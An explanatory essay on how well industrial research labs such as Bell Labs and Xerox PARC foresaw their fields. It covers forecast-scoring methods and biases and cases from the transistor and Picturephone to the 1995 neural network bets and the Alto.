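# How well industrial research labs have foreseen their own fields

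## What counts as foresight in a research lab, and how can it be scored?

An industrial research lab is a unit of a company that does research whose results may reach products years later, or never. General Electric opened the first one in the United States in 1900. The best known are Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, and Xerox PARC, the photocopier company's lab in Palo Alto. Microsoft, Google and the newer AI companies run large labs today. Researchers in these labs work years ahead of what is on sale, so it seems reasonable to expect them to know better than most people what is coming. Whether they did is hard to check, because "they saw it coming" can mean several different things, and the evidence for most of these is poor.

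### Why companies pay for research

In 1885 T. D. Lockwood, head of the patent department at the American Bell Telephone Company, said he was "fully convinced" that keeping a staff of professional inventors would never pay. The same business later built Bell Labs. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) treats Lockwood's view as typical of its day. Railways and telegraph companies bought their inventions from independent inventors, and used what labs they had to test materials and evaluate the inventions they were offered.

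Competition from European science changed this. General Electric's lighting business rested on Edison's carbon-filament bulb, and when the German chemist Walther Nernst invented a more efficient lamp, the American rights went to a rival, Westinghouse. General Electric's managers then approved an in-house research lab. In the 1910s, DuPont repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because nobody in the company understood them well enough. Universities could not supply the knowledge these companies lacked. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, which uses company data from the 1920s and 1930s, found that firms, especially large ones with few competitors, invested in science where their inventions depended on it and American universities lagged behind.

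A company may fund a lab as insurance, or to understand other people's inventions, without any particular view of the future, so the existence of a lab is weak evidence of foresight.

A lab differs from a university group mostly in that it answers to a company. According to the National Academies, the US National Science Foundation distinguishes basic research, which seeks understanding with no specific application in mind, from applied research, which starts from a need, and from development, which turns existing knowledge into materials, devices and systems. The University of Oregon's *Types of Research* reproduces the foundation's qualification for companies, whose basic research has no specific commercial objective but may be in fields "of present or potential interest" to them. A product developer also answers to the company, but works on something it has already decided to make.

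Labs have varied widely in how closely they worked with the business. The American Institute of Physics interviewed staff at 15 large companies, and Physics Today published the main findings in 2009. A manager who joined Kodak in 1982 found research and commercialisation "completely disconnected". A General Electric researcher recalled a first boss who spent 30 years there without visiting a business division. A researcher that isolated may know a lot about what a technology can do but very little about who would buy it.

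### Four things to foresee

A lab can foresee that something is possible, when it will arrive, what people will use it for, and who will profit. It can easily be right about some of these and wrong about others, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose that in 1970 a researcher at a textile mill writes a memo about cloth that changes colour with body temperature. The memo predicts that such cloth will work, that shops will stock it by 1975, that fashion houses will be the main buyers, and that the mill will take the profit. The cloth does work, but the early dyes wash out, and a version that survives the laundry arrives only in 1996. Fashion houses ignore it, but hospitals buy it for newborns' blankets so that nurses can spot a fever. The chemical company that owns the dye makes the money, since any mill can weave the cloth. The researcher was right that the cloth was possible but wrong about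 timing, use and profit. A company historian who quotes only the memo's opening line will make the researcher look farsighted, even though a director who invested based on the other predictions would have lost money.

Possibility is the easiest of the four to get right, especially when the forecast has no date, because nobody can ever refute "one day this will work". It is also the closest to a researcher's expertise. Profit is harder to predict because it depends on rivals. Within weeks of IBM's Zurich lab announcing high-temperature superconductivity, other groups had added important discoveries of their own. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher quoted by Arora and colleagues, concluded that IBM would have had to share the proceeds even if the field had made money. Nelson (1959) argued that large labs had not displaced the private inventor because technical advance is so hard to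 predict, and that established firms had trouble seeing the profit in radically new inventions.

### Stated and revealed forecasts

A stated forecast is a dated claim about the future, in words or numbers, that someone can later check. A revealed forecast is what a company appears to expect, judging by its spending, patents, hiring and cancelled projects. The two can disagree, and the evidence for each has its own weaknesses.

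A memo shows that its author held, or at least professed, a view on a particular day, but the company may not have shared that view, and the author may have been trying to sell something. At IBM in the 1990s, according to Physics Today, researchers had to produce a "story" about how their work might one day matter to the company's profits, and those without an adequate one lost their jobs. A forecast written under that pressure is partly a request for funding. Bets are rare, but they are better evidence of belief, because people who bet lose something if they are wrong, and the two sides have to agree in advance on what would settle the bet.

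Budgets show what a company would pay for, but their meaning depends on who controlled the money. From 1946 General Electric funded its central lab through a levy on the business units, and the lab's director could spend most of the money freely, so the lab's funding showed confidence in research generally. In the late 1980s a new head of research, Walter Robb, made researchers seek all their project money from those units. A project's funding then showed what a business manager expected from it, probably in the near term.

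A lab's choices between projects are better evidence of its foresight than its general research budget. In the 1970s many researchers at the drug company Merck were optimistic about halofenate, a cholesterol drug already in clinical trials. As Arora and colleagues recount, the new research president, Roy Vagelos, doubted it because it did not seem to block any enzyme in the body's production of cholesterol and its side effects were poorly understood. He gave priority to a team working on blocking one such enzyme. The team found an active substance in 1978, and the resulting drug won approval in 1987. Vagelos's decision counts as a forecast because he passed over a rival candidate that colleagues believed in.

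Patents mislead more often. The historian Leonard Reich showed that companies in the early radio industry did a great deal of research to strengthen their bargaining positions with each other. A patent from such a programme shows that the company wanted to own an idea, perhaps only to keep a competitor from owning it. A decision to give up a patent is a little more informative, though it may reflect legal costs.

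Court exhibits can prove what people inside a company knew and when, because the people who wrote them seldom expected the public to read them. But lawyers pick exhibits to win a case and may leave out memos that would weaken it. Memoirs can explain why people acted as they did, but they are the weakest evidence of what those people predicted.

### Hindsight, survivors and inventors

Memoirs are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was before it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, had students read short accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group was not told how the war ended, while each of the others read a different ending, presented as true. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been. Students who did not know the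 result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, compared with 57 per cent among those who had read that the British won. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than those who had not, by about 11 percentage points on average. The ending they read also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had slowly learned caution, but those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought this mattered much less. A historian who reads a lab's files knowing which technology succeeded is prone to the same bias.

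People misremember their own forecasts too. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, and memoirs of research labs are often written decades later.

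It is less certain how far this applies to scientists. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is real but moderate. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One with 890 participants succeeded, and two more recent ones failed. Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026) tested researchers directly, as Rubin describes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, by asking 351 presenters of conference posters how expected their results had been. If hindsight distorts scientists' view of their own predictions, those who had registered their predictions beforehand should have reported more surprise. They did not; the correlation was −0.01. This is some reason to trust researchers' accounts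 of fresh results, but a much weaker reason to trust a recollection of 1973 that someone has retold many times.

Survivorship bias affects the choice of what to study, because people judge by the forecasts and labs they remember and leave out the forgotten ones. Arora and colleagues count 201 large American public companies with substantial research spending in 1980, of which 184 published at least one scientific article that year. Popular accounts of corporate foresight return to perhaps half a dozen companies. Fame is also a poor guide to how much a company publishes. In the 1980s, General Electric published 603 articles a year and Xerox 343.

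The same filter works inside each lab. Anderson and Butler (2008), in *History of Physicists in Industry*, the full report of the physics institute's study, found research records "often scattered and lost". At many companies the only permanent traces were patent applications and high-level reports, which favour projects that produced results. If only correct guesses survive in the files, a lab can look prescient through luck. A lab whose staff make 20 independent guesses, each with a one-in-twenty chance of coming true, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one right.

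Inventing a technology is also different from predicting it. A working prototype shows that the technology is possible, but not when or how it will be used, or whether it will be profitable. It may not even reflect what the company expected. Kodak, 3M, Corning and Agilent let scientists spend 10 or 15 per cent of their time on projects that no manager had reviewed, so an invention from those hours shows what one employee found interesting. People who never built anything have also made good forecasts about technology.

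### Putting a number on it

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored on calibration and with the Brier score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent of them happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

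Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 80 per cent, and six come true. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.2 for each hit and 0.8 for each miss, which square to 0.04 and 0.64. The squares add up to 0.24 + 2.56 = 2.80, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.28, where lower is better. The forecaster was right more often than not but scored worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time, who would have scored 0.25 without knowing anything.

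A little algebra shows why. If a forecaster gives the same probability *f* to a set of events and a fraction *o* of them occur, the score is

*o*(1 − *o*) + (*f* − *o*)²

The left-hand term depends only on the events, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The right-hand term is the penalty for bad calibration, and claiming 80 per cent instead of 60 makes it 0.2² = 0.04. The penalty is zero only when *f* is 0.6, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the score.

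The meteorologist Glenn Brier designed the score for this purpose in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that existing marking schemes gave forecasters a reason to aim for a good score instead of stating what they believed. His version counts the gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so its numbers are twice the modern ones. The paper also shows how badly calibrated professionals can be. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained half the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more.

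A forecaster who gives every day the long-run average chance of rain will be well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. To score much better, the forecaster has to tell wet days from dry ones in advance and give the wet days chances closer to 100 per cent and the dry days chances closer to 0.

Very few of the surviving predictions from industrial labs can be scored this way, because researchers mostly wrote "soon" or "likely" instead of giving a probability, and often gave no date. Those who did give probabilities rarely gave enough of them to judge their calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten claims at 80 per cent will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight, so the example above could be bad luck. A single probability for a single event can almost never be proved wrong. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who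 puts the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s at 7 per cent, or at 98.6 per cent. The fact that no such war happened rules out only a forecast of 100 per cent.

Weather forecasters also have to score forecasts written in words. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide to their methods, recommends checking such forecasts by eye or sorting them into categories, such as yes or no. The history of industrial labs calls for a similar but weaker standard. A forecast counts if it appears in a document from before the outcome and is specific enough that one can say what would have made it false. It is then marked right, wrong or too vague on possibility, timing, use and profit separately, and the same people's misses are listed along with their hits. Forecasts implied by a company's actions also count, but only if the company gave something up to act on them.

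The scores also need a baseline, as Brier's did. In his worked example it rained on three days out of ten, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could do no better than say 30 per cent every time. Forecasters earned credit only for improving on that. For a lab, the baseline is what well-informed outsiders expected at the time. A researcher's correct forecast from 1970 earns the lab no credit if the trade press was already printing the same thing.

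## What did Bell Labs see coming, and what did it miss?

AT&T set up Bell Labs as a separate company in January 1925 to do research and engineering for its telephone system, a regulated monopoly. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, puts the staff at about 15,000 in the late 1960s and 25,000 in the early 1980s, shortly before a court settlement broke up the monopoly. Few did research (about 1,300 of 24,000 in the late 1990s, according to MIT Technology Review). Most developed equipment, which a sister company, Western Electric, manufactured for AT&T's own network. Managers did not count a new device as an innovation until it was widely used. Researchers at Bell Labs were therefore closer to the eventual users than most researchers, so it is fair to judge their predictions of demand as well as technology.

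### The transistor and the cellular telephone

Telephone exchanges in the 1930s connected calls with relays, metal contacts that an electromagnet opens and closes. Relays were slow and wore out, and Mervin Kelly, the director of research, wanted to replace them with something electronic. The evidence for this is the physicist William Shockley's recollection, long afterwards, of a 1936 conversation with Kelly. Shockley had by then won a Nobel Prize for the transistor, which gave him good reason to remember the conversation as prophetic.

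Kelly's spending is better evidence. During the Depression, when most companies and universities could not afford to hire, he travelled the country making offers to young scientists, including Shockley. AT&T did not have to pay for research on solid materials, and Gertner notes that other telephone companies did not do such research. In December 1939 Shockley wrote in a notebook that a semiconductor amplifier was possible in principle. After the war Kelly put physicists, chemists and engineers together in one team, and members of that team built a working transistor in December 1947.

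Transistors went into hearing aids first, then into military equipment and the telephone network, and later into small radios and computers. AT&T didn't open its first large electronic exchange until 1965, and even there speech still passed through metal contacts. In 1969, *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of Bell Labs' magazine, described engineers' plans to run their newest service on the No. 5 crossbar, an electromechanical switch whose design dated from 1945. Kelly was right about what was possible and how the telephone system would use it, but he gave no date. Much of the profit went to other companies, because the government let AT&T keep its monopoly on condition that it stay in communications and license its patents cheaply.

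The Bell Labs engineer Doug Ring described cellular telephony in writing in 1947. The year before, AT&T had opened a mobile service in St Louis with one transmitter for the whole city, a handful of channels and car sets that weighed nearly 80 pounds. AT&T's *Advanced Mobile Phone Service (AMPS)* recounts that Ring proposed a grid of small hexagonal cells, each with a weak transmitter, so that distant cells could use the same frequencies at the same time. He wanted coverage for any equipped vehicle anywhere in the country, and Morven's *More information on "Ring's Ma Bell* quotes his warning that this "cannot be realized for a long time to come".

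Ring was right about that too, though the delay was partly political. According to IEEE-USA InSight, AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, for more spectrum in 1946 and again in 1958, and got none until the FCC reopened the question in 1968. Ring's memo seems to have had little influence, because the young engineers who took up mobile telephony in the late 1960s had to rediscover the idea. One of them, Joel Engel, concedes in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that with more experience he would have shared some colleagues' worries about whether the system was feasible. A mobile radio of the time needed a separate temperature-controlled crystal, two or three inches tall, for every channel, and a cellular phone had to reach 800 channels.

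The plan AT&T filed in 1971 allowed for a great deal of growth. Cells would start with a radius of about five miles, and engineers would split the busy ones into cells of half that radius, then split those the same way. Each halving of the radius cuts a cell's area to a quarter, so about 16 of the smallest cells could cover the area of one original cell and carry many times the traffic. But the FCC spent years deciding which companies should compete with AT&T and, by Engel's account, allowed commercial service only in 1984. Scandinavian and Japanese companies had started earlier, using the published design.

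AT&T's business side expected very little of this growth. *When Media Are New*, by the media researchers John Carey and Martin Elton, repeats a report that the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in the 1980s to expect a total market of 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000. AT&T left the business, partly because of that forecast, and paid $16 billion to re-enter it about a decade later. *Wayne Perry* (2004), a blogger's notes on a talk by a director of AT&T Wireless, gives the company's forecast as up to 1 million and the actual number as 97 million. Both accounts are second-hand and may come from the same McKinsey study, but if they are roughly right, the forecast was about a hundred times too low.

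There had been signs of the demand. People joined long waiting lists for the old system even though it could carry only three calls at a time in Manhattan. By 1960 the magazine *Changing Times* was predicting hand-held portable phones, according to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology. Ring deserves credit for foreseeing this in 1947, but AT&T in the 1980s foresaw less than *Changing Times* had twenty years earlier.

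### Picturephone

AT&T made the opposite mistake with Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a black-and-white screen about five inches square. Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, described it in the lab's magazine in 1969 as an opportunity equal to the telephone itself. Unlike Kelly and Ring, he gave a date, predicting that before the end of the century Picturephone would "displace today's means of communication" and make many trips unnecessary, which would reduce the need for dense cities.

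AT&T also published sales forecasts, but sources disagree about some of the figures. Invention & Technology gives 100,000 subscribers by 1975, and Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities. Both give a million for 1980. The figure for the mid-1980s is two million or three million, depending on the source.

Picturephone service began in Pittsburgh in the summer of 1970, and a year later the city had 33 sets. A. Michael Noll, who did market research at AT&T, said the company expected to sell tens of thousands and sold a few hundred, as quoted in *The PicturePhone*, NYU's online exhibit about him. AT&T abandoned national marketing in 1973, after spending about $500 million.

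Molnar had plenty of evidence. He and his colleagues used Picturephone regularly between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters and agreed that it conveyed a lot that the voice alone did not. In February 1969 the company placed 41 sets in Westinghouse offices in Pittsburgh and New York, and Bell Labs described their acceptance there as "enthusiastic". But every person in that trial could call 40 others, many of them colleagues. A paying customer in Pittsburgh in 1971 could call 32 people and had no long-distance service. *And now this* (Hochheiser, 2015) puts the lease at $160 a month, or about $970 in 2015 money. The trial could test whether people with someone to call liked the device, but AT&T could learn very little from it about who would be first to buy one.

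Molnar also noticed that newcomers worried about how they would look on the other person's screen, and remarked that this showed how hard it was to predict people's responses to something new. He set the worry aside because it wore off among regular users, but Noll thought it was one of the main reasons people stayed away. Noll also recalled that AT&T's own research had found that businesses wanted to send graphics and had little interest in seeing faces. He concluded that once top managers commit themselves to a product, their staff pass on only the favourable findings.

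Writers still disagree about why the Picturephone failed. Noll argued in 1992 that people did not want to be seen, and that cost and technology hardly mattered. *Our love affair with the videophone* summarises a 2004 paper in which Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs also blamed the price, a weak economy and the fact that nobody else had one. Video calls became routine once they cost almost nothing extra and ran on devices people already owned, so dislike of being seen cannot have been as decisive as Noll believed. The historian Kenneth Lipartito, quoted in NYU's *Illusion of Failure*, argues that even a failed project of this size leads others to pursue the same idea. That may well be true, but an investor who had trusted the forecast for 1980 would still have lost their money.

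The spending on Picturephone could be defended even though the forecast was wrong. *When Media Are New* points out that a company can rationally launch a product with little more than a 10 per cent chance of success if success would be worth ten times what failure costs. AT&T could therefore have built Picturephone while believing it would probably fail, but nothing in Molnar's article suggests that he thought failure was likely.

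### Light, silicon and packets

Histories of Bell Labs often include a story about the laser that offers only weak evidence of poor foresight. Charles Townes, who worked out the laser's principle in 1958 with Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs, later recalled that the company's patent lawyers at first declined to file an application because light had never been important to communications. Only Townes's recollection supports the story, and the lawyers did file in the summer of 1958. Bell Labs researchers built the first gas laser in 1960, which they would hardly have done if their managers had shared the lawyers' initial view.

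For long-distance traffic, Bell Labs bet heavily on the millimetre waveguide, a hollow metal pipe that carried very short radio waves. The waveguide only made sense if the network needed enormous capacity, and Picturephone, its video-calling service, would have created that need. Bell Labs planned to fit two Picturephone signals into each "mastergroup" of 600 telephone channels on the L-4 coaxial cable, so each video call would displace 300 ordinary ones. A million subscribers would have swamped the existing lines. Engineers tested a waveguide in New Jersey in the mid-1970s, but Picturephone had already failed, and in 1970 Corning had made an optical fibre clear enough for practical use. AT&T never put the waveguide into commercial service. Bell Labs moved quickly into fibre once it saw Corning's results. Its engineers were right that the network would one day need the capacity, but they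 misjudged where the traffic would come from and what would carry it.

Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng made the first working MOS transistors, the type used in nearly every modern chip, at Bell Labs around 1960. Early ones were slower and less stable than the transistors the lab already had, and AT&T wanted parts that would last for decades in a telephone exchange. Other companies, including RCA and Fairchild, developed the device for uses where small size and low cost mattered more.

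Nobody in the telephone system was waiting for the MOS transistor. By contrast, when Morris Tanenbaum of Bell Labs tested a new kind of silicon transistor in March 1955, he was looking for a part that Western Electric could manufacture in quantity for the telephone system. He recognised it the same evening, writing in his notebook that it looked like "the transistor we've been waiting for" and "should be a cinch to make".

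Bell Labs' biggest miss was packet switching. A telephone network reserves a circuit for the whole call, while a packet network cuts data into short blocks that share lines with other users' data. Sharing suits computers because they send data in bursts. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation proposed the idea to AT&T in the 1960s, but the company turned him down. Gertner writes that Bell Labs managers also saw no value in the Arpanet, the research network that grew into the internet.

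Bell Labs had thought about computers. In the 1969 magazine, Irwin Dorros, who directed network planning, described how a customer would dial a computer on an ordinary Picturephone number and read its answers on the screen. Machines would exchange data over the same dialled circuits at about a million bits per second, about twenty times the speed of the first Arpanet lines, which opened that year and ran at 50,000. Dorros had a good idea of what people would use the network for, but he assumed it would be a telephone network.

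### Speech recognition and neural networks

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Labs who had worked on the first communications satellites, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people recognise words by using their knowledge of the language and the subject, so a machine that could transcribe anyone's speech would need something close to a native speaker's understanding, which he thought was far off. Machines that recognised a few words from a few speakers were feasible, but he could not see who would pay for them. He also wrote that most researchers in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building one system after another without doing experiments that taught anyone anything.

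Because Pierce had a say over budgets, the letter led Bell Labs to largely stop its work on speech recognition until after he left in 1971. The Defense Department's research agency took the opposite view and began a five-year programme on speech understanding that year. By the end of the programme, a system at Carnegie Mellon University could handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

Pierce was right about the timing, since reliable dictation for any speaker took decades, but he was too pessimistic about demand. In 1992 AT&T itself began using a recogniser limited to a few phrases, such as "collect", to handle calls that had needed an operator. His argument that recognition required understanding also failed, because the systems that became useful in the 1990s relied on statistics from large collections of recorded speech, without understanding it. A manager who accepted his conclusion would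 have avoided some bad projects, but might also have turned down the approach that worked.

A quarter of a century later, on 14 March 1995, two Bell Labs researchers who disagreed about machine learning put two bets in writing, each for a good dinner, with their colleague Yann LeCun as witness. Larry Jackel headed a group that worked on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. These networks learn by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network and adjusts the strength of the connections. Vladimir Vapnik was the leading advocate of support vector machines, a rival method that had a much better mathematical theory and took less skill to get working.

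Jackel and Vapnik made two bets. In the first, Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would have a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, explaining why big neural networks trained on large data sets worked well. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would also win if he worked out the theory himself. In the second, Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in his right mind would still be using neural networks essentially like those of 1995, and Jackel took the other side.

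Each man lost the bet he had proposed. There was no such theory in 2000, and people were still using such networks in 2005. Vapnik came closer to being right than this suggests, because by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, although it was still used in practice for jobs like detecting credit card fraud.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of several people who independently invented backpropagation, later showed the signed page in a lecture. He said both men had been wrong about what was holding neural networks back. Computers had been thousands of times too slow and the sets of labelled examples hundreds of times too small, he said, so the networks were not hopeless and did not need a better theory. He added that researchers had set the initial connection strengths too low. Hinton had spent his career on these networks and was speaking with hindsight,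 but the later success of deep learning, the current name for work on large neural networks, supports his main point.

Jackel and Vapnik were well informed when they made their bet. Five months earlier, in October 1994, both had co-authored a comparison of methods for reading handwritten digits, which Bottou's *Convolutional Networks* lists among his joint papers. The shortage of computing power was also well known. Bottou recalls that one leading group's speech network had taken weeks to train on a supercomputer, and that he found a way to do similar work on an ordinary workstation. Yet Jackel and Vapnik bet on theory, the subject they argued about, and neither bet mentioned how fast computers or data sets would grow. Vapnik did not change his mind afterwards. According to NYU Tandon's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture by the Father of Machine*, he told an audience years later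 that learning machines need clever analysis more than they need big data.

### AT&T on the eve of the internet boom

In the spring of 1995, *Wired* published Richard Rapaport's long account of a visit to Bell Labs, *What Does a Nobel Prize for Radio Astronomy Have to Do with Your Telephone?* Waring Partridge, AT&T's vice president for multimedia strategy, told him several times that the successful technology company of the future would probably come from telecommunications. Partridge thought the computer industry had too much invested in the microprocessor box, whereas telephone companies had a tradition of making everything work together. Elon University's database of early internet predictions classes the remark as a paraphrase, so the wording is Rapaport's.

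Partridge was wrong. The companies that came to dominate the internet grew out of computing and the web. In 2005, AT&T was small enough for one of its former regional companies to buy it.

The researchers Rapaport met on the same visit did much better. Dave Kristol showed him video that played from a server without a full download, a jukebox of recordings on the network, and a way to pay online without telling the seller who you were. Eric Sumner, who led development of new consumer products, expected companies to send new software to machines customers already owned. Arno Penzias, the head of research, pointed to optical amplifiers and to sending several wavelengths down one fibre, and both later raised network capacity enormously. Daniel Stanzione, the incoming president, named broadband, wireless and client-server computing as the networks that mattered.

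But Sumner's own product was a box that put telephone messages, faxes and stock prices on the television set. Rapaport observed that Partridge thought of interactive television as a telephone.

### Do the errors have a pattern?

The table shows how accurate each forecast was on possibility, timing, demand and outcome. Outcome means whose design won or who made the money. A dash means the forecaster made no clear claim.

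| Forecast | Possibility | Timing | Use and demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly on electronic switching, 1930s | Right | – | Right | – |
| Ring on cellular telephony, 1947 | Right | Right but vague | Right | – |
| Molnar and AT&T on Picturephone, 1969–70 | Right | Wrong | Far too high | Wrong |
| Dorros on computer data, 1969 | Right | – | Right | Wrong |
| Pierce on speech recognition, 1969 | Right, for the wrong reason | Right but vague | Too low | – |
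| AT&T on mobile subscribers, 1980s | – | Wrong | Far too low | Wrong |
| Jackel on a theory of neural networks, 1995 | – | Wrong | – | – |
| Vapnik on the end of neural networks, 1995 | – | Wrong | Too low | Wrong |
| Partridge on the leading industry, 1995 | – | – | – | Wrong |

When people at Bell Labs said that something could work, they were nearly always right. Their errors were mostly about demand, which they both overestimated and underestimated, and about whether a rival design would beat their own. They were better at predicting demand for things that customers already had. Penzias recalled, in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Arno Penzias*, that as the Second World War ended, people at the lab could see that a booming economy would strain a telephone system still operated by hand. They only needed to extrapolate an existing trend to predict this.

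The sample is tiny compared with the more than 100,000 laboratory notebooks that AT&T's archive held in 1995. Survivorship bias also probably makes Bell Labs' forecasts of what would be possible look better than they should.

AT&T's monopoly helps explain what Bell Labs foresaw. The company could add what MIT Technology Review calls a "research tax" to every phone call, and no competitor was going to overtake it while Shockley's group learned about semiconductors. Economists usually expect little innovation from a monopoly, but Galambos (1992) treats AT&T as an exception and credits Theodore Vail, an early head of the company, who changed its structure and culture.

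The monopoly also gave AT&T little practice in guessing what people would choose. For decades it owned the telephones and decided what customers could have. According to NYU, Picturephone was the Bell System's first major failure in the market, so Molnar had no earlier flop to learn from. Regulation may have added to the problem. Regulators let AT&T earn a set return on the capital it invested, and economists have argued since the 1960s that such a rule encourages companies to build too much. Picturephone and the waveguide both fit that argument. AT&T's motive with packet switching was more ordinary. An incumbent has a weaker incentive to develop something that would displace its own profitable product, which is known as the replacement effect. By the late 1990s, with the monopoly gone, the lab's new head of research, Arun Netravali, was telling staff to become "an attacker of yourself" because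 the internet would disrupt the telephone business anyway.

But a good part of the pattern has nothing to do with monopoly. AT&T had already lost its monopoly when Partridge spoke and when Jackel and Vapnik made their bets. Forecasters with no network to protect also misjudged demand badly. *When Media Are New* collects six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s for videotex, an early online service that sent pages of text over telephone lines. The middle estimate was about nine million American households by 1990, and the actual number was about one million. In 1998 Wall Street analysts expected 30 million satellite phone users by 2006, but there were roughly half a million that year. AT&T's forecasts for Picturephone and mobile phones were bad, but outsiders' forecasts were often just as far off.

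## Did Xerox PARC foresee personal computing, and did Xerox waste what it knew?

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, when copiers had made it rich but growth in the copier business was beginning to flatten. Xerox's chairman, Peter McColough, had told investors that the company would develop "the architecture of information". McColough credited the phrase to his speechwriter, who later said that neither of them had a specific definition of it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985). Unlike Bell Labs, which had a telephone system to supply, PARC had no comparable customer inside its parent company, and its researchers mostly chose their own projects.

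PARC's researchers built on earlier work. ARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded work on interactive computing in the 1960s, and Robert Taylor, who had run that programme, recruited many of PARC's computer scientists. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, had demonstrated an electronic office at a San Francisco conference in 1968. PARC therefore deserves little credit for the idea that office workers would one day use computers directly. It added a forecast about prices and was willing to spend money based on that forecast.

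### Buying tomorrow's computer early

Butler Lampson, one of the computer scientists Taylor managed, later described the method in *Personal Distributed Computing* (1988). Researchers predicted how hardware would develop, built a new kind of system five to ten years before anyone could sell it, and used it for their own work. They relied on computing getting cheaper, as Gordon Moore had forecast for chips in 1965. Lampson estimated that PARC's personal computer, the Alto, would have cost $40,000 as a product in 1974 and found few buyers. The lab was confident that such a machine would become affordable "before we could figure out what to do with it". In 1984 a personal computer with four times the memory and disk storage, though half the display, cost about $3,500, which was a fall of about 22 per cent a year even without counting the extra memory.

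In *Why Alto*, a memo of December 1972, Lampson argued for building 10 to 30 machines at about $10,500 each. He presented them as a test of the lab's theories about cheap, powerful personal computers. If the theories were wrong, he wrote, "we can find out why". Charles Thacker and Ed McCreight had started building the first one in November. A Xerox executive had insisted that such a project needed 18 months, and Thacker had bet that he could do it in three, but it took a little over four. *Xerox Alto, the Interim Dynabook and Smalltalk* puts production at about 50 of the first model and more than 1,500 of the second by 1980.

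Using the Alto every day led to much of what PARC became famous for. The screen felt small, so programmers let windows overlap. Larry Tesler thought the mouse was a bad idea and set out to prove it. He brought in people who had never seen a computer, let them edit text with cursor keys for an hour, and then showed them the mouse. Within a few minutes they had stopped using the keys, and Tesler changed his mind.

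In his memo, Lampson had also proposed linking the machines with a single coaxial cable, which became Ethernet. A computer waits until the cable is clear, then sends its message in an addressed packet. If two packets collide, each sender waits a random time and tries again. Bell Labs' managers had seen no value in packet networks, but PARC's researchers had worked with one at ARPA and wanted another for their own building.

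The laser printer began in Xerox's copier business. Gary Starkweather, a researcher at Xerox's lab in Webster, New York, wanted to use a laser to draw a page directly onto a copier's drum. His superiors thought nobody in Webster would listen to him, so Xerox moved him to PARC. By 1973 his printer was printing documents sent from Altos over Ethernet.

### What PARC staff wrote at the time

Two years earlier, *PARC Papers for Pendery and Planning Purposes* (Damouth, Urbach and colleagues, 1971) had given Xerox's planners a set of forecasts by PARC researchers. In it, Richard Shoup predicted that by 1980 a single chip costing less than $50 would hold the processor of a medium to large computer of 1971. Processor chips at that price existed by then, although the cheapest were less powerful than he had in mind. He also thought that small computers would spread through the home as electric motors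 had. For storage, he expected magnetic bubbles, a Bell Labs invention, to cost a tenth or a hundredth as much as memory chips by the 1980s, and he thought spinning disks would soon be overtaken. But bubbles never got that cheap, and disks remained standard for decades.

Alan Kay and Starkweather disagreed about when screens would replace paper. Kay, who wanted a portable computer that children could use, thought screens should be "well on [their] way" to doing so in 1980. He said the minimum acceptable display for that year was a flat screen, in colour or black and white, weighing less than ten pounds. Starkweather expected the change at the end of the century or later. His forecast was much closer, though he was promoting a printer and so had an interest in predicting that paper would last.

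James Mitchell estimated that a basic office system with a screen, keyboard and pointing device would cost $3,000 to $4,000 per station in 1971 and $500 to $600 per person by the 1980s. When Xerox brought out its Star workstation in 1981, three users needed equipment costing over $100,000, or more than $33,000 each. The comparison is a little unfair to Mitchell, because he left out development costs and had a much simpler system in mind, but a planner who trusted his figure would have expected a mass market far too soon. Another of the papers repeated AT&T's mistaken forecast for Picturephone in 1980.

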